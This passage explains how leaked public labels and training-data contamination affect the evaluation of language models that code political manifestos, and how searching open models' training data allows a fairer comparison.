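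Memorising public labels normally raises a model's score, so a poor score on them is a useful warning. A model that finds only 30 percent of the "law and order" sentences in public manifestos will probably do no better on similar texts that nobody has coded. The researcher should read some of the errors before rejecting the model, since some of the official labels are wrong. But paying people to code a new sample makes little sense if the model fails even on texts whose labels it may have seen.

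Public labels can also support a fair comparison of fully open models, whose training data anyone can search. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) advises researchers to start with small, open models, partly because of leaked benchmarks. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) shows what a search can add. Its researchers first looked for signs of memorisation by asking Qwen3.8-27B to guess hidden words in two-sentence test items. The model correctly guessed 43 to 70 percent of them, but mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When the researchers hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, it guessed 23 to 35 percent, and some of these could have been ordinary good guesses.

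Researchers could check more directly whether OLMo had seen test items by searching its training data. The data contained many of the source texts behind ANLI, a reasoning test, but the test items themselves appeared only rarely. To compare open models on manifestos, a researcher could search each model's training data, remove every sentence that appears with its code in any of them, and score all the models on the remaining sentences.
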